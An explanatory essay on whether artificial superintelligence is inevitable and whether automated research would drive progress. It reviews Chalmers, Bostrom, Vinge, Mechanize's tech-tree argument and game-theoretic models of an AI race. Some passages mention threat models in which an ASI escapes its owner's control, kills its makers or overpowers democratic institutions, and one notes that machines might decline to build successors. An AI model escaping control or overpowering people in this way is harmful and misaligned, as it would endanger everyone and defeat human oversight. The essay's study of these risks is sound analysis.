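# Is Artificial Superintelligence Inevitable, and Would Automating Intelligence Automate Progress?

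## Superintelligence, inevitability and automated progress defined

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would outperform people, and even large organisations, at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Many of the largest AI companies are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match a single person across the same range of work. Their progress has revived two claims. The inevitability claim is that someone will build ASI whatever people now choose, unless technological development stops altogether. The automated-progress claim is that machines will become the main driver of all further progress once they can do research.

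The claims are separate, but people often make them together because the argument that no country or company could risk refusing superintelligence assumes that it would bring large and rapid advantages. Most of those advantages would come from automated progress. If machine researchers sped science up only a little, a country or company that refused them would give up much less.

### What AGI and ASI mean

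Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) vary, and many are vague. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, offers fairly concrete ones. It defines an AGI as a system that performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and an ASI as one with superhuman abilities across virtually everything people do. The ASI definition excludes programs such as AlphaGo, which beats every human player at the board game Go but can do nothing else.

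An ASI, as defined here, would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole research field, who spend ten years on a single problem. It would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because people with unlimited tools could build an ASI and give it the problem, so no machine would ever count as surpassing them. A system that equalled human experts at everything, without exceeding them, would fall between AGI and ASI.

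Full automation of work is a separate concept, because it concerns who does the jobs and at what price. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Firms could then automate an enormous amount of intellectual work even if the best models never became more capable. Capable AI might also exist without full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that AI might do research as well and as cheaply as people while slow adoption or regulation kept people in the job. Likewise, an ASI could exist in a country whose laws still required human judges, and automating plumbing would still require a dexterous robot. The distinction between AGI and ASI is less clear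 for large groups, since enough cooperating AGIs might amount to an ASI.

As of December 2026, AI systems are far ahead of people at some things and behind at others. In November, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. Anthropic's model Claude helped to find it (The Straits Times, *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof by computer and certified it within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In tests by the nonprofit METR, leading models finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). Their judgment is weaker. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff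 found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

### Four meanings of "inevitable"

People who call superintelligence inevitable may mean any of these:

- ASI is possible: nothing in physics or the theory of computation rules it out.
- ASI will come eventually, given enough time.
- ASI will come soon, say within ten years.
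- ASI will come whatever people choose.

Only the last is the inevitability claim, and none of the others entails it. Suppose a city has funded a bridge and construction has begun. The bridge is possible, it will be built one day, and it will very probably open next year, but the council could still cancel it. Predicting that it will open means partly predicting that the councillors will still want it, which they most likely will. Similarly, someone who thinks a ban on ASI would work can still put the chance of ASI by 2035 at 90 percent, because they don't expect a ban.

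The essay *On Inevitability* (2026) criticizes one version of the confusion, the step from "it will happen eventually" to "so we might as well build it today". It suggests attaching a number of years to the word, as in "10-inevitable" or "50-inevitable". This helps distinguish "eventually" from "soon", but it doesn't clarify the fourth meaning, since an event can be near-certain within ten years because everyone with a say will choose it.

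The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) draw a related distinction in *Making AI Inevitable* between two views held by people who expect AI to transform society. The "strong" view is that the transformation is certain, while the "weak" view is that it is likely if some conditions hold. They place the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the weak camp, at least in his 2009 work, because he required that current technological trends continue and that superintelligence prove feasible. Whether the trends continue is partly a matter of choice, because they depend on continued spending on chips.

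The difference has practical consequences. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, found that witnesses and senators treated AI as inevitable. Senator Blumenthal went on to argue that pausing or curbing its development was unfeasible. The hearings were about AI in general, but the same inference applied to ASI would also work only on the fourth meaning, because a senator who believed only that the technology was possible, or even close, could still vote to stop it.

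### Chalmers's argument and its defeaters

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the case for superintelligence into premises and a conclusion, so that critics would have to say exactly where they thought it failed. Chalmers used three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. (The yardstick is an individual, where DeepMind's is an organisation.) In slightly shortened form the argument runs:

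1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

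Chalmers offered two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it much faster. After criticism, *The Singularity: A Reply* gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, because intelligence may be an extraordinary fluke, and any beings able to wonder about it would be on one of the rare planets where it happened.

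The second premise depends on whether the method that produces AI is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but doing more of it doesn't yield geniuses. Copying a brain more exactly doesn't make the copy more intelligent either. Machine learning looks extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Chalmers thought people would find an extendible method even if the first AI came from a method that was not.

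The third premise is the most contested. It depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines builds a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain never gets much past 21 percent, however many generations follow. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to the argument, but he found the thesis plausible on balance. The intelligence explosion would also matter less if machines kept getting better at programming without getting better at science or at making peace.

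Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war or a resource shortage. People might also lose interest in the work or actively prevent it by legal, financial or military means, and advanced machines might decline to build successors. This definition is narrower than "anything that would prevent superintelligence", a definition that would have made the conclusion nearly trivial. For instance, if machines turn out to lack the ability to design better ones, that would make a premise false without being a defeater.

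Chalmers therefore concludes only that superintelligence will come if nothing of this sort stops it. Deriving the inevitability claim from this requires adding that neither disinclination nor active prevention will stop it. (The claim already makes an exception for a disaster that ends technological development.) Chalmers did not add this. He thought human or machine motives were the most likely defeaters, though he found it far from obvious that any would occur, and he doubted that prevention could last indefinitely. He also considered the reply that a single AI+ determined to build better successors would be enough. That might be right if such a system came first, but otherwise other AI+ systems could keep it in check.

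### What automated progress assumes

The automated-progress claim rests on three assumptions of its own. The first is that research is mostly cognitive work, such as reading, framing hypotheses, designing experiments, writing code and interpreting results. The second is that machines can do all of that work, including choosing which problems are worth a year's effort. The third is that research won't run short of anything else it needs, such as laboratory time, data, chips, electricity, money or official permission.

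Any of these could fail while the others held. If AI agents can help with only some parts of research, perhaps because they lack taste, a shortage of human labour may hold up the rest, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Even if machines take over every cognitive step, training a large model still takes time, computing power and energy, which is why Genewein and colleagues say that AI is not an "armchair science".

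The claim is also weaker than it may sound, because "main driver" refers to a share of the work, not a speed. Machines could do nine tenths of all research while discoveries arrived no faster than before, if good ideas were getting harder to find. An intelligence explosion, in the usual loose sense, is an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for a stricter case, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. The mechanism people usually have in mind is the software feedback loop, in which better AI does more AI research, which yields better AI, with the stock of chips held fixed. The generation time is how long one pass through the loop takes.

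Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort, written *r*. This is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research put into it doubles. Suppose machines do all the research. If *r* is 2, doubling total research makes the software four times as efficient, so the same chips can do four times as much research in the next round, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.5, the same doubling raises efficiency by only about 41 percent, and progress slows.

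### Inputs and growth

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay the same. If the elasticity of discoveries with respect to research staff is 0.5, increasing staff by 10 percent increases discoveries by about 5 percent.

Two inputs are substitutes when one can replace the other, as gas heating can replace electric heating. They are complements when each needs the other to be useful. With ten buses and four drivers, only four buses can run at once, and adding more buses doesn't change that. Driving is then what economists call a weak link, an essential task that limits total output however well everything else goes.

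The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and below 1 the inputs behave like complements. In the standard formula with two equally weighted inputs, starting from equal amounts, and an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply of one input can at most double output if the other stays fixed. Much of the dispute over automated progress depends on this elasticity, with machine thinking as the unlimited input and laboratory experiments as the fixed one.

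Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues put the yearly gains at about 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from greater spending and 3 times from better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year, with considerable uncertainty about each factor.

Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same proportion in each period, as in 1, 2, 4, 8. It is faster than exponential when each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an endless series of doublings would fit into two years. Mathematicians call the end point of such a series a singularity. Genewein and colleagues, citing the philosopher Thorstad, describe sustained growth of this kind as a strong assumption.

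S-shaped growth is nearly exponential at first and then levels off. In a school of 1,000 pupils, the number who have heard a rumour may double every hour in the morning, but growth slows by the afternoon because hardly anyone is left to tell. Most individual technologies seem to follow this path. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, as described by Fisher and Severini, accepts this but argues that each technology is succeeded by one that grows faster, so the overall trend stays exponential. Genewein and colleagues think that friction will probably slow the growth produced by AI doing AI research long before any singularity. The point at which it would slow is unknown, and the competing growth rates are hard to measure reliably while the process is only starting.

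## The case that superintelligence will be built whatever people choose

Chalmers left open whether people might lose interest in superintelligence or join together to prevent it. Proponents of inevitability think neither would stop it for long. Their oldest argument is that anyone who refuses the technology will lose out to a competitor who doesn't. Later writers added evidence from the history of invention, and some have extended the argument to every civilisation in the universe.

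### Competition between rivals

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, used the word "singularity" for the moment when technology creates intelligence greater than human. Fisher and Severini recount that he called this inevitable in print in 1983 and thought it didn't matter which technical process brought it about. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that every advance in automation brings such a great economic, military or even artistic advantage that outlawing such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Progress would continue, he wrote, even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He called the singularity an "inevitable consequence of the humans' natural competitiveness and the possibilities inherent in technology".

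Vinge's claim was conditional. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and he took seriously the chance that it can't. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against thinking machines. Some researchers also suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which would have left the computers of 1992 as much as ten billion times too weak. In that case, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s. Otherwise, he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave almost no argument that human-level machines would lead to superhuman ones, writing only that there was little doubt they would follow shortly.

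Vinge left some room for choice, writing that people have the "freedom to establish initial conditions" and so might make the outcome less hostile to them. But he also thought that rules strict enough to make a superintelligence safe would make it less able, so competition would favour the dangerous versions. This makes it unclear how much people could influence the outcome.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies competing to build powerful AI, makes a similar argument about today's companies and governments. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the recipe is so simple that powerful AI can almost "emerge spontaneously from the right combination of data and raw computation", and that its creation was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor. He also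 argues that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if every democracy held back, authoritarian states would carry on because nobody can enforce an agreement. He does think democracies could slow those states for a few years by denying them chips, and use the time to build more carefully.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by trial and error, argued for this in four steps in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at human-level intelligence. Fourth, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. Sutton concluded that AI, or humans augmented by it, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now.

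The whole competition argument depends on Sutton's opening premise that humanity is divided. That is true today, but politics could change in the time researchers might need. The argument also depends on what the rivals expect to win. If two countries each believe that ASI would let its owner dominate the other, each has a reason to build it whatever the other does. If both believe instead that ASI would escape its owner's control and kill everyone, neither has anything to gain by being first. So Vinge can be right that fear wouldn't hold governments back only if at least one capable government doubts the danger or thinks it worth risking. Fisher and Severini point out that belief in inevitability can itself add to the pressure, since anyone convinced that a rival will succeed has more reason to race.

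### The completion conjecture

Competition is a reason to expect people to hurry, but Nick Bostrom gives a reason to expect superintelligence even if nobody does. His technological completion conjecture, proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases. A technology is "possible" here if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

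The conjecture rests on the idea that short-term decisions affect the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones eventually arrive. A neglected capability may come by an indirect route, or general improvements in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds. A government that cancelled all ASI research tomorrow, for example, would not stop progress in chips, mathematics or brain science, any of which might make ASI easier to build later.

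If ASI is possible, this conjecture comes very close to the inevitability claim, and both make an exception for an end to technological development. But the conjecture gives no date, and Bostrom notes that people may obtain a capability and never use it. It is also about capabilities, not particular machines. If the relevant capability is solving problems that defeat the best human organisations, enhanced human brains might supply it without any ASI. Vinge listed brain-computer interfaces and biological enhancement among the routes to his singularity.

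Bostrom described two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be so difficult that no amount of work would ever reach it. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though the rest of science continued. A permanent, successful ban on ASI would be an example of the second. The conjecture therefore assumes that no such ban will last, so anyone who uses it against a ban needs a separate argument that the ban would fail.

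### The technology tree

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, have tried to make that argument from history. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley floor.

Barnett and colleagues begin with the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before people learned to grind lenses, or light a house with electricity before people learned to generate it. These dependencies form a "tech tree", which they argue people discover rather than design.

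Proponents' main evidence is that inventors working independently often reach the same result at almost the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found a way to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in the molten mineral cryolite and passing an electric current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran his jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain the following month. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of an invention in progress, for an almost identical design.

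Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who considered multiple discovery the normal pattern in science and thought that discoveries made only once needed explaining. They say OpenAI's language model GPT-4 fits this pattern. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

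Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separate for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities laid out on rectangular grids, currency, the concept of zero, a hereditary nobility and tax collectors. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which different societies will find, just as vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera-like eyes.

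The steps so far leave open whether a society can turn down an invention it knows about, and the last step addresses this. Barnett and colleagues accept that societies have held back nuclear power and human cloning, but they attribute this to good substitutes for nuclear power and very slow benefits from cloning. They argue that people may delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, but will not forgo it. They think AI is such a technology, because machines can in principle perform any task, and a nation that refused them would quickly fall far behind.

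The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar case in *Progression of the Inevitable*, adding that measured trends, such as the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, have not wavered when people tried to shift them. But chipmakers planned and paid for each new generation, so steady effort could also explain the steady trend.

### From automated jobs to superintelligence

Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation is inevitable, meaning that machines will replace people in virtually every job. Their reason is that automation can scale further than tools that help workers. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. This can be profitable even if the robots clean no better than a person, so the argument could be entirely correct even if nobody ever builds ASI.

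The argument needs two more premises to reach ASI. One is that machines can go far beyond human level. The usual reason for believing this is that full automation would include AI research, which would create a software feedback loop. How far the loop would go depends on the returns to research effort. Sutton, like Vinge, mostly takes this premise for granted.

The other premise is that someone will still want ASI enough to build it once human-level machines are cheap and plentiful. Competition gives some reason to think so, since a drug company whose machine chemists only match its rival's would profit from better ones. But Barnett and colleagues also hold that people can easily restrain a technology when a good substitute is available, and millions of cheap human-level AI researchers might be a good substitute for ASI. A country that kept those researchers and refused ASI would lose only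 the extra benefits ASI could bring. Those benefits could be enormous if ASI solved problems that no number of ordinary AGIs could. If enough AGIs working together could do nearly as well, the country would lose little by refusing ASI, but refusing would also achieve little, because the group might already amount to an ASI.

### Every civilisation

The broadest version of the inevitability claim covers any civilisation that keeps developing technology. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, supported it with what he called the "Intelligence Principle". The principle holds that the effort to preserve and increase knowledge and intelligence is the main force driving cultural change, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". According to Dick, any society that had the chance to raise its intelligence, through AI or genetic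 engineering, would take it "or fail to do so at its own peril".

The remark about peril implies that a society could choose not to build superintelligence but would suffer for it, most obviously at the hands of rivals that did build it. A civilisation with a single government and no visitors from other planets might face no such peril.

Dick applied the principle to the whole history of the galaxy. He estimated that intelligent life could have appeared there four or five billion years ago. He thought that a technological civilisation lasting more than 1,000 years would almost certainly become "postbiological", with artificial intelligence replacing biological intelligence. If the biological phase lasts about a thousand years and the postbiological phase about a billion, only one civilisation in a million is biological at any time. Amodei can imagine the same story happening on "thousands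 of worlds".

Dick acknowledged that the evidence was weak. There is no widely accepted theory of how cultures evolve, even on Earth, so he extrapolated from current trends and from the forecasts of AI enthusiasts such as Kurzweil. The figure of 1,000 years is therefore a guess about Earth applied to other civilizations. He allowed that the forecasters might underestimate moral objections, but expected the objections to lose force over the long run.

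In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) suggests that ASI may be a "Great Filter", a barrier that keeps most civilisations from lasting long and would explain why astronomers have found no sign of others. AI-controlled weapons might start a nuclear war, or an ASI might wipe out its makers, for instance with an engineered virus. Settling other planets would offer some protection, but AI advances much faster than space travel, so the catastrophe would come while everyone still lives on one planet. Garrett estimates that a civilisation able to communicate by radio typically lasts 100 to 200 years.

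Garrett checks this against the Drake equation, which estimates the number of such civilisations in the galaxy, *N*. The equation multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fractions that lead to planets, life and technology, and by the civilisations' average lifetime, *L*. He takes 0.1 for the astronomical factors combined and an optimistic 0.1 for the biological and social ones, which makes *N* about 0.01 × *L*. A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilisations in the galaxy, few enough for radio surveys to miss.

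The silence fits other explanations just as well, because nobody knows the biological factors, and Garrett notes that biologists suggest far smaller values. If these factors together came to one in a billion instead of one in ten, even civilisations that lasted a billion years would give an *N* of only 0.1. The calculation also cannot show that every civilisation builds ASI, because Garrett assumes this.

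Another difficulty is that astronomers see no trace of an ASI, although Garrett himself says that one that destroyed its makers would be well suited to spreading through the galaxy. A nuclear war that destroyed the machines as well would explain the absence, but such a war might come before anyone had built ASI. Dick's scheme also implies that a civilisation could end before building ASI, since he accepts that civilisations lasting less than a few hundred years would not become postbiological. The only technological civilisation anyone has observed is our own, and it has not yet built ASI.

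### What the history of invention supports

Kelly reasons that if discoveries were inevitable, several people should often make the same one independently, and the historical record shows that they do. But this would also happen if several capable people were pursuing an invention and nobody tried to stop them. If Hall had died in 1885, Héroult would still have found the process, but we can't tell from this case what would have happened if every country with competent chemists had banned it, because no country tried. Lists of multiple discoveries also include only things that people discovered, so they omit any invention that everyone declined to make.

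The inventors worked independently, but under shared conditions. Bell and Gray were in the same country under the same patent law, and Hall and Héroult had learned the same chemistry. These conditions help to explain why they converged, and a collective decision such as a law or a treaty can change such conditions for everyone at once. Choices also helped create the conditions for GPT-4, since companies' decisions to spend heavily on chips were part of the reason the computing power to train it existed by 2020.

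The evidence from isolated societies is better, because the Aztecs and the Spanish shared so little. It supports the view that large settled populations are likely to develop farming, cities and writing. It gives less support to the idea that every society makes full use of what it discovers. Ancient Mexicans put wheels on small clay figures but, as far as archaeologists know, never on carts, probably because they had no large animals to pull them.

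Industrial science arose only once, in Europe, and then spread by trade, imitation and conquest. Nobody can say whether other societies would have developed it on their own, because none was left alone for long enough. Bostrom accepts that if history were rerun, invention might continue slowly without an Industrial Revolution. This matters because ASI would have to come from industrial science, and the cases of convergence all concern much older technologies.

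The economist Matt Clancy draws a more moderate conclusion from the history in *Are Technologies Inevitable* (2022). He argues that chance has a large influence on technology, because existing ideas can be combined in a vast number of ways, inventors explore these combinations haphazardly, and a design that gets an early lead tends to keep it. But the useful combinations may be few, and people can discover the same regularities in nature by many routes. Clancy suspects that major kinds of technology turn up eventually, but that policy can have a big effect on their timing, order and details. If this applies to ASI, it would plausibly be built eventually, but whether that happens soon would be largely open to choice.

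Defenders of the inevitability claim can fairly reply that industrial science, however lucky its origin, now exists in dozens of countries, and that what matters is where it leads from here. Clancy's conclusion is also about societies where technology already improves as a rule. Multiple discovery supports their case more than the objections suggest. If no particular inventor is essential, a refusal has to include nearly everyone able to build the technology, and one country's ban would do little more than delay it.

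A refusal to build ASI also has to last. If a worldwide ban has a 1 percent chance of breaking down each year, it has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a century and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving five centuries. But if the ban becomes more secure with age, so that the risk halves each year from 1 percent to 0.5 percent to 0.25 percent and so on, it has about a 98 percent chance of lasting forever.

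Bostrom's account of how neglected technologies arrive gives a reason to expect the risk to rise instead. As chips and general knowledge improve, building ASI would take fewer people and less money, so the ban would have to become stricter to keep the risk at 1 percent. The ban might keep it there if better technology also made violations easier to detect, or if the ban limited progress in chips as well.

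## The case that building superintelligence is a choice

Whether a ban on ASI could last for centuries is a separate question from whether anyone has to build ASI now. In *On Inevitability*, Fernando Borretti points out that thermodynamics makes human extinction inevitable in the long run, but nobody takes that as a reason to hurry it along. He writes that human action, unlike a sunrise, is not inevitable.

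The fact that people would have to choose to build ASI doesn't by itself show that it is avoidable, since people often act very predictably. A better argument is that although probably no single engineer or company could stop ASI, it doesn't follow that all of them together couldn't. Voters jointly decide an election even though one vote almost never does. Anyone who argues that ASI is inevitable has to explain why people who could jointly refuse it won't. The usual explanations are that it would be too profitable to refuse, that rivals would build it anyway, and that history is heading toward it.

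### Profit

Borretti compares the argument that profit makes ASI inevitable to the idea that nobody would leave a trillion-dollar bill on the ground. His main reply is that people wouldn't get to keep the money. ASI might make the economy grow explosively, but people would lose control of the machines and take no part in that economy. He adds that rich countries already heavily regulate profitable activities, including housebuilding.

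The main reply persuades only people who expect to lose control of ASI. A company that thinks it can control its machines still has a reason to build them, as does an investor who expects to make a fortune from the systems that come before ASI. Because the builder keeps the profits while everyone shares the danger, a company can profit from a project that is terrible for the world. Governments exist partly to deal with cases like this, but a government may hesitate to intervene if it thinks a foreign rival will keep building.

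### Rivalry as a two-player game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that two writers it quotes have mistaken the race for a prisoner’s dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any treaty would be very unstable, because falling a few months behind could mean falling behind permanently. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that deterrence wouldn't help either, because a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building an ASI and "firing" it are the same act.

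In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building, regardless of what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither built. In a coordination game, each side prefers to match the other's choice. The essay uses a simple model to determine which game two countries are playing. If neither builds, nothing changes. If only one builds, it wins and the other loses, unless the builder loses control of its ASI, which is a catastrophe for both. If both build, each has an even chance of reaching ASI first.

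Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10 and a catastrophe is worth −90. The average payoffs to country A then depend on the risk that the winner loses control:

| What the countries do | Payoff to A at 5% risk | Payoff to A at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only B builds | −14 | −26 |

At 5 percent, A should build whether B refrains (5 versus 0) or builds (−4.5 versus −14). B reasons the same way, so both build and both end up worse off than if neither had. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Aschenbrenner and Ash have in mind. At 20 percent, building alone is worse for A than neither building, so A will refrain if it trusts B to refrain. If A expects B to build, A will build too, because −18 is better than −26.

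With these values, the game changes at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, because a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The threshold would be 1 percent if a catastrophe were 99 times as bad, and 50 percent if it were only as bad as winning is good. Ash thinks restraint would make sense only if the risk were well above 50 percent, which in this model means treating the end of humanity as no worse than victory is good. The disagreement is therefore about the payoffs, and knowing that the two sides are rivals doesn't settle it.

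Borretti answers the worry about China by arguing that if Americans can understand why ASI would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese. That would make this a coordination game, but only if both governments believe ASI would be catastrophic. It also matters whether each government thinks the other believes this.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who wants to race should already accept payoffs of this kind. The case for racing assumes that ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, even at the risk of war. A system able to defeat a superpower could also defeat the country that made it if it escaped control. And whoever controlled it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

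They accept that a government might still build ASI out of fear. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own ASI if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. It considers all these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that cut the risk of holding back to below 10 percent would reverse that decision.

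Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect, because both sides would lose so much in a race. How reliable the checks must be depends on the risk. With the payoffs in the table, A should refrain at 20 percent risk if it is at least 44 percent sure that B is refraining. At 12 percent risk, it would need to be about 81 percent sure. Just above the risk level where the game changes, almost any doubt that the other side is refraining is enough to restart the race.

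Other models reach similar results, although some are about how carefully countries build rather than whether they build. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. One of them always gets AGI. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone is greater than the shared harm from the extra risk. If the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, restraint is easier to sustain when normal development earns them a lot in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round.

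Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a country that races has a 15 percent chance of losing control if it wins. When the rivals are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty about what ASI requires, their formulas imply that both countries will race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each will pause whatever the other does. Between those values, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. If the winner's advantage is 30 percent smaller, the threshold below which both race falls from about 1.6 to about 0.8.

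If one country is ahead, it may pause while the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding more countries would make restraint harder. They think governments are becoming more worried about losing control, and cite opinion polls, open letters and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence is indirect, since a government can fund a safety institute and still want to win. Their "moratorium" is also temporary. Even when both countries pause, one of them eventually wins safely under the formula, so the result supports building ASI later and more carefully, and has little bearing on never building it.

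A third possibility is that neither side would want to stop even if both could. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who always develop AI safely earn 59 points each on average. Two who always cut corners earn 68, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so cutting corners is better for both unless the risk of disaster is above about 13 percent. People who think the real risk is small and the benefits huge, as the founders of Mechanize appear to, would see no reason for both sides to stop.

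### Rival readings of history

Some people think ASI is humanity's destiny, whatever the payoffs. Borretti calls this a superstition and argues that the trends they cite would support other futures equally well, such as one in which people upload their minds to computers.

Fisher and Severini find that readings of history drive much of the debate about AGI, including among technical experts. They trace it to questions that knowledge of current AI can't settle: whether intelligence is possible outside biology and whether people would recognise it, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall as new obstacles appear.

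Such forecasts have a poor record on both sides. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that the rate of progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, prefers S-shaped curves. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at around 72 percent, but in the United States it has since passed 90 percent. Neither man could tell from his data which curve the trend would follow.

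Surveys of experts may have the same problem. Bostrom relied on them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Fisher and Severini note that only 31 percent of those asked in the more recent survey replied, and that people who already took AGI seriously were probably more likely to answer. All this is a good reason to doubt anyone who is certain ASI is coming, but it doesn't show that people could stop it, because an uncertain future may still be outside anyone's control.

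### Steering and acting together

In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago likens the belief in a fixed technological future to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. Drago argues that people invent technologies rather than uncovering them in a set order, and that they can steer which ones come first. He also argues that AI that helps workers may be able to compete with AI that replaces them. He thinks the choice matters a great deal because full automation could leave most people with no income or bargaining power.

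The second counterclaim relies on what Drago and others call differential technological development, or speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. People can develop better protections without first developing more dangerous technologies. Drago's example is renewable energy, which investors and governments supported for years before it could compete with coal.

For the third, he argues that people who fear replacement will be a huge market for tools that keep them employable, and that products with many customers improve quickly. He would combine these tools with narrow systems, each superhuman in a single field. He admits that this may not work, and that the market could shrink if too many customers lose their jobs first. A society that steers toward building its shields first might also still build the arrows later, so Drago's argument is stronger against the idea that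 choices make no difference than against the idea that ASI will come eventually.

Drago also says that the determinist position can't be tested. If Barnett and colleagues explain every technology that people have forgone by saying its advantages weren't large enough to make it irresistible, no example could prove them wrong. This is a fair complaint about how they treat the past. But they have said in advance that AI's advantages are overwhelming, so a lasting refusal of advanced AI would count against them.

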